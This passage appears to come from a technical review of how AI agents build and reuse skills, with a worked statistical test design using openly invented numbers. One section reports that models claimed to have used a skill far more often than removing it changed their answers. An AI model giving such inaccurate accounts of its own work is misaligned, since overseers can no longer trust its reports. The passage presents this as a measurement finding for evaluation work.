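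The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%). The tasks differed mainly in how the model chose the word to copy. In the name task, some heads suppressed the wrong name. The same heads were active in the colour task, but their signal was too noisy to help. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they did in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is better evidence of reuse than the overlap, because the adjustment also affected later heads as expected from the name task.

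Two tasks can use the same attention head without sharing a routine. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that the same head may respond to different facts in another task, or affect later parts of the model differently. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews the evidence since Merullo and colleagues' work and concludes that models can reuse circuits, but that researchers shouldn't assume they do in a new setting.

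*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a useful control, comparing the damage from disabling a task's own circuit with the average damage from disabling other tasks' circuits. If disabling the conversion circuit lowers accuracy on conversion by 40 points, but disabling the extraction circuit lowers it by 38, then the conversion circuit matters but is hardly specific to conversion.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ran this kind of experiment on six models, using all 2,070 ordered pairs of 46 tasks. Disabling neurons that mattered for language tasks caused grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact. Disabling those that mattered for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Language and physical reasoning are much broader divisions than the parts of an expense report, each of which probably needs both language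 and reasoning.

### Subgoals in models that predict actions

A subtask also lasts for many steps, so a model that carries one out needs some way to stay on it and then stop. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for such a mechanism in small models trained from scratch on navigation. The agent either moves around a grid or controls the joints of a simulated four-legged robot, and in both environments it has to visit coloured places in a given order while avoiding walls and other colours.

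The models learned to predict each next action from recordings of expert agents. The recordings didn't state the experts' goals, but probes on the grid model could still identify the current subgoal. The researchers then trained one controller per subgoal, which changes the activity e in the middle of the model:

e ← e + Ue.

U is a table of learned numbers for one subgoal, such as going to blue. Switching on the controllers in the right order solved longer tasks whose subgoals came in orders the models hadn't seen. Inserting a controller worked best near the middle of the model, although probes could read the subgoal all the way to the last layer. So information can remain readable after the point where changing it has the most effect.

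In that experiment, people chose when to switch controllers. The researchers next trained a second network, the metacontroller, to do this without subgoal labels. At each step t, it proposes a new controller code z̃ₜ and mixes it with the previous one:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁.

When βₜ is near 0, the current controller stays active, and when βₜ is near 1, a new one replaces it. The switches came almost exactly where the experts had moved on to a new subgoal. Each controller therefore had a way of acting and a stopping point, as an option does. When the researchers trained the metacontroller and the underlying model together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again. This suggests that the original model had learned the divisions before the metacontroller found them.

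The divisions also made it possible to learn harder tasks that gave a reward only at the end. The original model, which sampled one action at a time, succeeded in roughly one attempt in a million, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from and did not learn the tasks within a million attempts. Learning which controllers to use led to a high success rate. But Kobayashi and colleagues had built the tasks from separate subgoals, so there were distinct parts to find, and they urge caution because the setting was so controlled.

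### From toy worlds to language models and agents

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. Their prompts listed two to four small programming subtasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They filled in the code for the earlier subtasks and looked for the next subtask in the model's activity.

They found 122 attention heads that carried the signal. Using only those heads' output at the end of the previous line, a separate run of the model described the next subtask correctly about 60% of the time. With their output at the indentation of the new line, it was correct over 90% of the time. Copying the signal from a Python program into a C++ one made the model write the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases, so the signal evidently represents the operation rather than the particular code.

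When the researchers hid the description of the next subtask from about 93% of the heads in the upper layers, leaving only the 122 with access, the model still usually completed the subtask. It also usually did so when they hid the description from only those 122. Performance fell sharply only when they hid it from a broader set of 250. The model has backup routes, so a tester who disables a part and sees no change can't conclude that the model doesn't normally use that part.

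The model seems to keep referring back to the prompt to determine which subtasks remain. When the researchers gave the 250 heads a different list of subtasks, the model wrote the next item from that list about 94% of the time. In another experiment, they copied the heads' progress signal from a run that had finished one more subtask, and the model skipped that subtask about 57% of the time, compared with 3% for random heads. The study shows that a model can represent a subtask in a portable form. It does not show that a model can divide a task into subtasks itself, because the prompts supplied the list.

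A full agent is harder to study. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent on live websites and collected 2,071 actions. About a third were invalid, meaning they referred to buttons or fields that weren't in the list the agent had to choose from. Before the agent wrote anything, a probe ranked a random invalid action as riskier than a random valid one 80% of the time. Changing the activity along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invalid actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. A small change to the list's format removed much of the effect.

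Adjusting particular heads and layers corrected at most 8.9% of the errors. Circuit methods work best on pairs of runs that differ in only one respect, but a single different click takes a web agent to another page, after which the runs are no longer comparable. The agent also drew on different information at different times. In half of the valid steps, it had already used the same value, so it could recover that value from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

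That study examines errors, not subtasks. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) covers complete trajectories in research, coding and work with tables, but it measures how agents use their layers. No one seems to have found a reusable subtask inside a full agent and shown that changing it doesn't affect the other subtasks. The direct evidence for subgoals comes from toy navigation tasks and short, controlled coding prompts.

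### Rewarding an agent for reusing skills

If agents reuse little because they have had no reason to learn how, training should help. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, tested this with a method called SAGE. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on AppWorld, where each scenario contains three similar tasks. They first trained the model to imitate trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then applied reinforcement learning to pairs of tasks from the same scenario, and the model could use functions it had saved in the first task during the second.

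Each task earns up to 1 point for its result. The agent earns an extra point on the second task for solving it with a skill from the first, and an extra point on the first task if it solved that one too. With no partial credit, the rewards are:

| First task | Second task | Reward for first | Reward for second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved | Solved with a skill from the first | 2 | 2 |
| Solved | Solved without one | 1 | 1 |
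| Failed | Solved with a skill from the first | 0 | 2 |
| Solved | Failed with a skill from the first | 1 | 0 |

Saving a skill is therefore worthwhile only if the skill is useful later. The results below are for the normal test set, averaged over three runs. A scenario counts as solved only if the agent solves all three of its tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Scenarios solved | Steps per task | Tokens generated per task |
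| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning without a library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| SAGE, library kept empty | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
| SAGE, with its skills | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |

SAGE generated 59% fewer tokens than the agent trained without a library, but 78% of that reduction remained when its library was empty, so reuse of saved skills can't explain that part. The trained model may have learned useful routines or just picked up Claude's shorter way of writing. The token figures also exclude the text the agent reads, including its skills.

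The skills account for nearly all the reduction in steps and for 5.9 of the 8.9 points gained on scenarios, or about three of the 56 scenarios in the test set. Rewarding only the results of the two tasks, without the bonus for reuse, gave 55.4% instead of 60.7%, so the bonus probably helped.

In the main test, the system knew which tasks belonged to the same scenario and offered only skills from that scenario. When it had to find the skills itself, the share of scenarios solved ranged from 56.0% to 60.1%, depending on the search method. SAGE therefore shows that training can improve reuse between close variants of a task, which is much easier than applying a skill learned on expenses to invoices.

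### Learning to combine skills the model already has

SAGE keeps its skills outside the model. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model can learn to combine skills held in its weights. They taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 functions that change strings of letters, with meaningless names that gave no clue to what the functions did. One function removes vowels and another removes repeated neighbouring letters. Applying them to "banana" in that order gives "bnn" and then "bn", while the reverse order gives "banana" and then "bnn".

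The researchers then trained copies of the model in different ways, without showing the definitions again. They tested the copies on combinations of functions that the model had learned individually but hadn't practised in this second stage.

| Second stage of training | One function | Two functions | Three functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90% | below 25% | near 0% |
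| Imitating its own correct solutions to two-function problems | – | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | – | 64% | 27% |

If errors came only from the single functions, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time should solve about 0.9² = 81% of the two-function problems and 0.9³ = 73% of the three-function ones. The first model did far worse, so it could compute the single functions but couldn't combine them. Over half of the answers that models like it gave to three-function problems ignored the combination. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, that mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors came from the single functions.

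The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on string combinations raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned the basic arithmetic skills the puzzles required, and it failed completely without them.

Later studies disagree about how much of this comes from reinforcement learning. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, taught models to write programs that transform grids. A model that had seen only single operations did not learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. After it imitated 250 two-step programs that no single operation could replace, it solved 33.6% of two-step problems in at least one of 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then helped it solve a few more problems,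 but not longer ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning extended combinations to longer chains only if the earlier training had included some combinations.

A result from Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, may explain part of the disagreement. Let p be the share of attempts in which a model combines two steps in a useful way, and let Δ be how much more often those attempts succeed than the others. Among successful attempts, the share with the combination is higher by

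p(1 − p)Δ / P(success).

Suppose a model combines the steps in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in 50% of those and 5% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 9.5%, and the combination appears in 53% of the successes, so rewarding success strongly reinforces the combination. If the model never combines the steps, there is no combination to reward. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5% of three-function problems at the start of reinforcement learning, while Ma and Anand's had no successes to reinforce.

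The studies agree more about what to practise. Kong and colleagues left one part out of the reinforcement learning and found that only problems combining it with other parts, not practice on the part alone, repaired the gap. Larger models benefit from combined problems too. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 78.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 58.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. These results come from reasoning problems with checkable answers, rather than long tasks with tools and changing surroundings.

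### Adding an internal check to a behavioural test

With an open model, a tester could check whether the agent's two freshly written conversion programs come from the same routine inside the model. The tester would find the parts that matter for conversion in the expense task, then disable them and any backups in the invoice task. If conversion fails while extraction still works, and disabling an equal number of random parts does much less harm, the two tasks share a component that the library count missed.

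But the shared routine might multiply by a remembered exchange rate, and that error would show up only in the agent's results on receipts with different dates. Even if the routine were sound, the agent would still use tokens to write the same code every week. Outsiders can't run the internal check on closed models, so they have to rely on what the agent does.

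## A complete test worked through with numbers

To test an agent from the outside, a tester needs related tasks, a log of the agent's actions, and control over what the agent can carry from one task to the next. The example below tests the office agent that handled the receipts and invoices in this way. The tasks and results are invented, except for figures attributed to a named study.

### Making the tasks

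The test has 20 families of eight tasks. The agent learns on three tasks from each family and sees the other five only after the tester has frozen its skill library. That makes 60 learning tasks and 100 held-out tasks.

Before writing any tasks, the tester writes a reference library of 12 procedures and notes which tasks will need each one. Sixteen families need at least one of these procedures, and four have nothing to share. For example:

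| Family | What its tasks share | A learning task | A held-out task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amounts | Use the amount due, not the total before tax | Add up last month's hotel receipts | List the supplier invoices above 500 euros |
| Currencies | Use the exchange rate for the document's date | Put a Danish travel claim into euros | Compare foreign quotes from three different months |
| Duplicates | Count a purchase once, even if it has two documents | Match emailed receipts to scans of the same receipts | Check whether a supplier billed one delivery twice |
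| Travel odds and ends | Nothing | Rename a folder of receipts | Find a lost booking number |

The tester needs the reference library to settle in advance what the tasks have in common. A tester who decides this after reading the agent's skills will tend to conclude that the tasks share whatever parts the agent wrote. Neither the agent nor the person who writes the human library sees the reference library.

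The held-out tasks change surface details, such as the document type, language, layout and wording of the request. If they were all hotel receipts again, a skill that looks for one chain's heading would pass. In each of the 16 families, one held-out task includes a tempting wrong answer, such as an outdated version of an invoice. Peng and colleagues also put outdated revisions and decoy records in their harder tasks.

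Another held-out task combines the family's procedure with one from a different family, because parts that work separately can fail together. *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learned Gomoku, a board game won by placing five stones in a row. One agent's skills were sound individually, but the script that called them put blocking the opponent's threat ahead of taking its own win. As a result, the agent missed a one-move win in all 20 games.

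The agent works in simulated office software because mistakes in a real mailbox can be impossible to undo. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built working copies of Gmail, Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack for *ClawsBench*. They hid the relevant items among filler, restored the same starting state before each run, and graded the agent by comparing the databases before and after the run. Lei and colleagues checked trajectories for shortcuts such as fixed values in code. This check would catch a conversion script with last month's dollar rate written into it.

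A pilot run without memory helps the tester drop families that are too easy. The closest real counterpart to this test, *Socratic Skill Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 22 families with 155 held-out cases. It kept only families with at least two imperfect results in screening, but agents without skills still averaged 90.4 out of 100 on the office tasks, which left little room for improvement. The tester doesn't favour tasks that human-written skills make easier, although SkillsBench does.

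### Families with nothing to share

The tasks in the other four families all mention travel or receipts but have no procedure in common, so a good agent doesn't use its skills on them. An agent that opens its expense-report skill whenever it sees the word "receipt" would have a high reuse count in the other 16 families, so the test includes these four to detect it.

*Skill or Skip?* (2026) found that both helpful and harmful skills can look relevant to a task, which makes it hard to choose when not to use one. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents could find only general-purpose skills, none written for their tasks. Kimi's success rate fell from 21.8% to 19.8%, while Claude, which used skills in just 16% of its runs, scored 3 points above its baseline. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that models that are good at using skills that apply aren't always good at avoiding skills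 that don't, so the tester should report the two abilities separately.

### Five conditions

The agent attempts the same 100 tasks in five conditions:

| Condition | What the agent has | What the tester can rule out if the agent's own library does better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | Nothing from earlier tasks; it can write helper scripts but loses them after each task | Extra computation, and the benefit of writing a helper for one task |
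| Raw trajectories | Records of its attempts at the learning tasks | Retained context |
| Unrelated library | Skills it wrote for other kinds of work, equal in length to its own library | A general benefit from well-organised instructions |
| Own library | The frozen skills it wrote after the learning tasks | – |
| Human-written library | Skills a person wrote from the same learning tasks | – |

If the human-written library helps, the tasks leave room for improvement and the agent can use a good skill.

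All five conditions get the same total token budget, which covers learning, writing skills down, and attempting the held-out tasks. Zhang points out that the tester has to set the limit and the rule for dividing it in advance, because the amount an agent uses is itself a result. The agents with no memory and the agents with the human-written library skip the learning phase, so they can make longer attempts at the held-out tasks. The log includes each agent's first finished answer as well as its final one.

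To create the unrelated library, the agent learns on 60 tasks about calendars and slides that need none of the 12 procedures. The tester then trims this library to match the agent's own in the number and length of its skills. Huang (2026) used a similar control in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* to test skills that a model had written about data work. The control skills explained how to set up office supplies and were within 1% of the data skills in length. Models solved 67.5% of the tasks with the data skills, 66.9% with the office-supply skills and 68.3% with neither, so the content of the data skills made no measurable difference. But Huang had no expert-written skills for comparison, so it isn't clear whether even a useful skill would have raised the scores on those tasks.

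An unrelated library is an imperfect placebo because irrelevant instructions can change what an agent does, so the test also includes a condition with no memory.

### Repeating the runs

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores was noise between runs of the same configuration. The tester therefore runs each condition three times and, following Huang, counts a task as solved if the agent solves it in at least two runs. Each run with the agent's own library starts with a new learning phase, because a single library could be unusually good or bad. Zhu and colleagues also used three separate learning runs.

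More repeats have diminishing returns. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), answering every question four times halves the variance of the average score, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Even on a fixed set of tasks, detecting small gains takes many repeats. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that it takes about nine runs per agent to detect a gain of 2 points and 36 to detect a gain of 1.

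### Wins and losses

Suppose these are the results, in tasks solved:

| Condition | 80 tasks in families with a shared procedure | 20 tasks in families with nothing to share | All 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 37 | 12 | 49 |
| Raw trajectories | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Unrelated library | 35 | 11 | 46 |
| Own library | 49 | 13 | 62 |
| Human-written library | 61 | 12 | 73 |

The agent's own library beats the raw trajectories by 10 points. Because both agents attempted the same tasks, the tester can compare them task by task:

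| | Solved with raw trajectories | Failed with raw trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved with own library | 44 | 18 |
| Failed with own library | 8 | 30 |

The 74 tasks with the same outcome in both conditions don't help to decide which is better. On the other 26, the library wins 18 and loses 8. If the two conditions were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

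p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀⁸ C(26, k) / 2²⁶ = 0.076,

where C(26, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 26. By the usual threshold of 0.05, a gain of 10 points on 100 tasks is therefore not significant.

This is the exact version of McNemar's test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too cautious and recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives a p-value of 0.052 here. The approximate version divides the difference of 10 by √26 and gives a p-value of 0.050. The tester has to choose among the three versions before seeing the results, because choosing afterwards would let them pick the p-value they prefer.

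If beating any one of three controls would count as success for the library, the tester also needs to correct for multiple comparisons. Holm's method, which the Python package *evalci* (2026) includes, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. A claim that the library beats all three controls doesn't need this correction, because every comparison has to pass.

### How many tasks the test needs

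Let g be the true gain and d the share of tasks on which the two conditions disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 0.05 level, a test needs about

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

tasks. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. With g = 0.10 and d = 0.26, n is about 200. With 100 tasks, the test would miss a true gain of this size about half the time. More agreement between the conditions helps. If they disagreed on only 15% of tasks and the gain were still 10 points, about 115 tasks would be enough.

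These calculations treat the tasks as independent, but tasks in a family are alike. If the agent writes a good skill for duplicates, it may win several tasks in that family at once. The 18 wins and 8 losses might be spread like this:

| Result with own library, compared with raw trajectories | Families |
| --- | --- |
| 3 more tasks solved | 2 |
| 2 more | 4 |
| 1 more | 2 |
| Same number | 9 |
| 1 fewer | 1 |
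| 2 fewer | 1 |
| 3 fewer | 1 |

To allow for this, the tester resamples families instead of tasks. This is like writing each family's five results on a card and drawing 20 cards at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some families will come up more than once and others not at all. The tester calculates the gain for those 20 cards and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gains run from about −3 to 23 points, whereas resampling individual tasks would give about 0 to 20.

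*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) used this method on 201 tasks built from 47 templates. How much grouping matters depends on the benchmark. Miller found that ignoring groups of related questions shrank the standard error to a third of its correct size on one reading test but barely changed it on another. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), accounting for task families widened each side of the intervals by at most 1.9 points, but that benchmark has 146 families for 210 tasks, so most tasks share a family with few others.

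The number of tasks has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of held-out tasks per family and r is the correlation between results in the same family. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives this formula for grouped patients. For the invented results, r is about 0.2, so with five tasks per family the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The test then needs about 360 tasks, or 73 families.

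Adding more tasks to the same 20 families wouldn't be enough, because however many tasks each family had, the full set would never be equivalent to more than 20/0.2 = 100 independent tasks. It is better to write new families, even though each needs its own learning tasks.

### Swapping one skill

A swap test is narrower and often gives a clearer result. The tester changes one skill and checks whether the results change only on the tasks that need it. In this example, four families need the currency-conversion skill, so changing it should affect only 20 of the 100 held-out tasks.

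The tester first replaces the skill with an equivalent version that has the same steps in different words, then with a faulty version that uses the exchange rate for the day the agent does the work instead of the rate for the document's date. The rest of the library stays the same. The tester also runs the original again to measure how much the results vary by chance. When Ban and colleagues ran one of their Gomoku agents twice without any memory, it chose a different move in 46.7% of positions.

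| Version of the conversion skill | Solved, of the 20 tasks that need it | Solved, of the other 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14 | 48 |
| Original, run again | 13 | 49 |
| Equivalent | 14 | 47 |
| Faulty | 5 | 48 |

With the faulty version, the agent fails nine more of the tasks that need conversion and no more of the others. If it had also failed more of the other tasks, it would probably be using the skill where it doesn't belong. The equivalent version tests whether the skill works only because of how it happens to be worded.

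Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, ran swaps like these with 12 models on logic problems. The correct skill raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy by 49 points from a baseline of 39%. A paraphrase raised it by 47 points, and the same skill under another name raised it by 43. A different procedure under the original name raised it by only 7, so the gain evidently came from the procedure rather than the name.

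When a faulty skill does no damage, the result is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues gave the models a version that allowed them to apply rules backwards, and most did about as well as with the correct skill, though GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 19 points. An agent may ignore a faulty skill, or follow it and correct the mistake. In the office test, the converted amounts can help distinguish these cases, because an agent that follows the faulty version will get exactly the figure for the wrong day's rate.

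Asking the agent whether it used the skill is no substitute for removing the skill and checking whether the answer changes. In 3,600 of Hu and colleagues' logic runs, models claimed to have used the skill 95% of the time. Removing the skill changed the answer in only 32% of the runs with that claim, about the same as the 34% for all runs.

Swapping every skill in a large library would take too many runs. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) instead hides random subsets of skills and estimates each skill's effect by comparing runs with and without it. The paper warns that a skill can help on some tasks and hurt on others, with an average effect near zero, so the tester should also look at the results for each task.

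### Matching the results to an explanation

These are the patterns to look for in the 16 families that share procedures:

| Pattern | Likely conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's own library beats no memory, raw trajectories and the unrelated library; a faulty skill affects only the tasks that need it, in more than one family | The skill is a component |
| The own library does no better than no memory; the agent used each skill only in the task where it wrote it, and putting the skill in the prompt of a related task doesn't help | The skills are single-use helpers |
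| The own library beats the no-memory agent's first answers but not its final answers | Extra computation caused the gain |
| The own library and raw trajectories both beat no memory by a similar amount; swapping skills changes little | Retained context caused the gain |
| The own library does no better than no memory because the agent seldom opens the right skill; putting that skill in the prompt raises success | Missed retrieval is hiding a useful skill |
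| The own and unrelated libraries help equally | Any organised instructions would have helped |
| The agent opens its own skills without benefit, but the human-written ones help | The agent writes poor skills |
| The agent does well on tasks that need one procedure and badly on those that combine two | The parts don't fit together |

When retrieval fails, the log usually contains no skill calls rather than many wrong ones. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), the share of runs in which agents loaded no skill rose from 9.2% to 50.8% as the researchers added 1,000 irrelevant skills to the library. When the agents did load a skill, it was usually a relevant one. *Skill-Use* found the same kind of failure in libraries of only 10 to 30 skills.

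The patterns can also overlap, and a difference that could be due to chance doesn't count as a pattern. In the invented results, the swap test supports calling the conversion skill a component, since four families depend on it. We can't yet tell whether the whole library is better than keeping the raw trajectories, because the interval for that comparison includes zero.

### A cheaper version

With three runs per condition, the full test takes 2,760 runs, including the learning tasks and 900 runs for the swap test. A small team could use eight task families, including two whose tasks share no parts, with two learning tasks and three held-out tasks in each. It could keep three conditions (no memory, raw trajectories and the agent's own library) and swap one skill for a faulty version, rerunning the original skill as a control. This smaller test takes about 400 runs.

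The main loss is precision. With 24 held-out tasks and the same similarity within families, the test would reliably detect only gains of roughly 40 points, even if the library never lost a task. Repeating each task more times doesn't fix this. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times in each of three conditions and resampled the tasks, keeping each task's five attempts together. Treating every attempt as independent typically made the intervals about 1.5 times narrower, which would have overstated the study's precision.

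With so few families, a simple alternative to resampling is to reverse the signs of the families' gains in every possible combination and count how often the total is at least as far from zero as the real one. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) notes that a related method has only 2ᴳ possible samples for G groups. If the library helps in all six families that share a procedure and makes no difference in the other two, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁶, or 0.03. With only five families that share a procedure, it would be 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold even if the library helped in all five.

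The team should therefore start with the swap test, where it can expect a large effect, and choose a skill that several families need. If every total is still correct with a faulty conversion skill, the team can check the log before paying for the other runs, to see whether the agent opened the skill.
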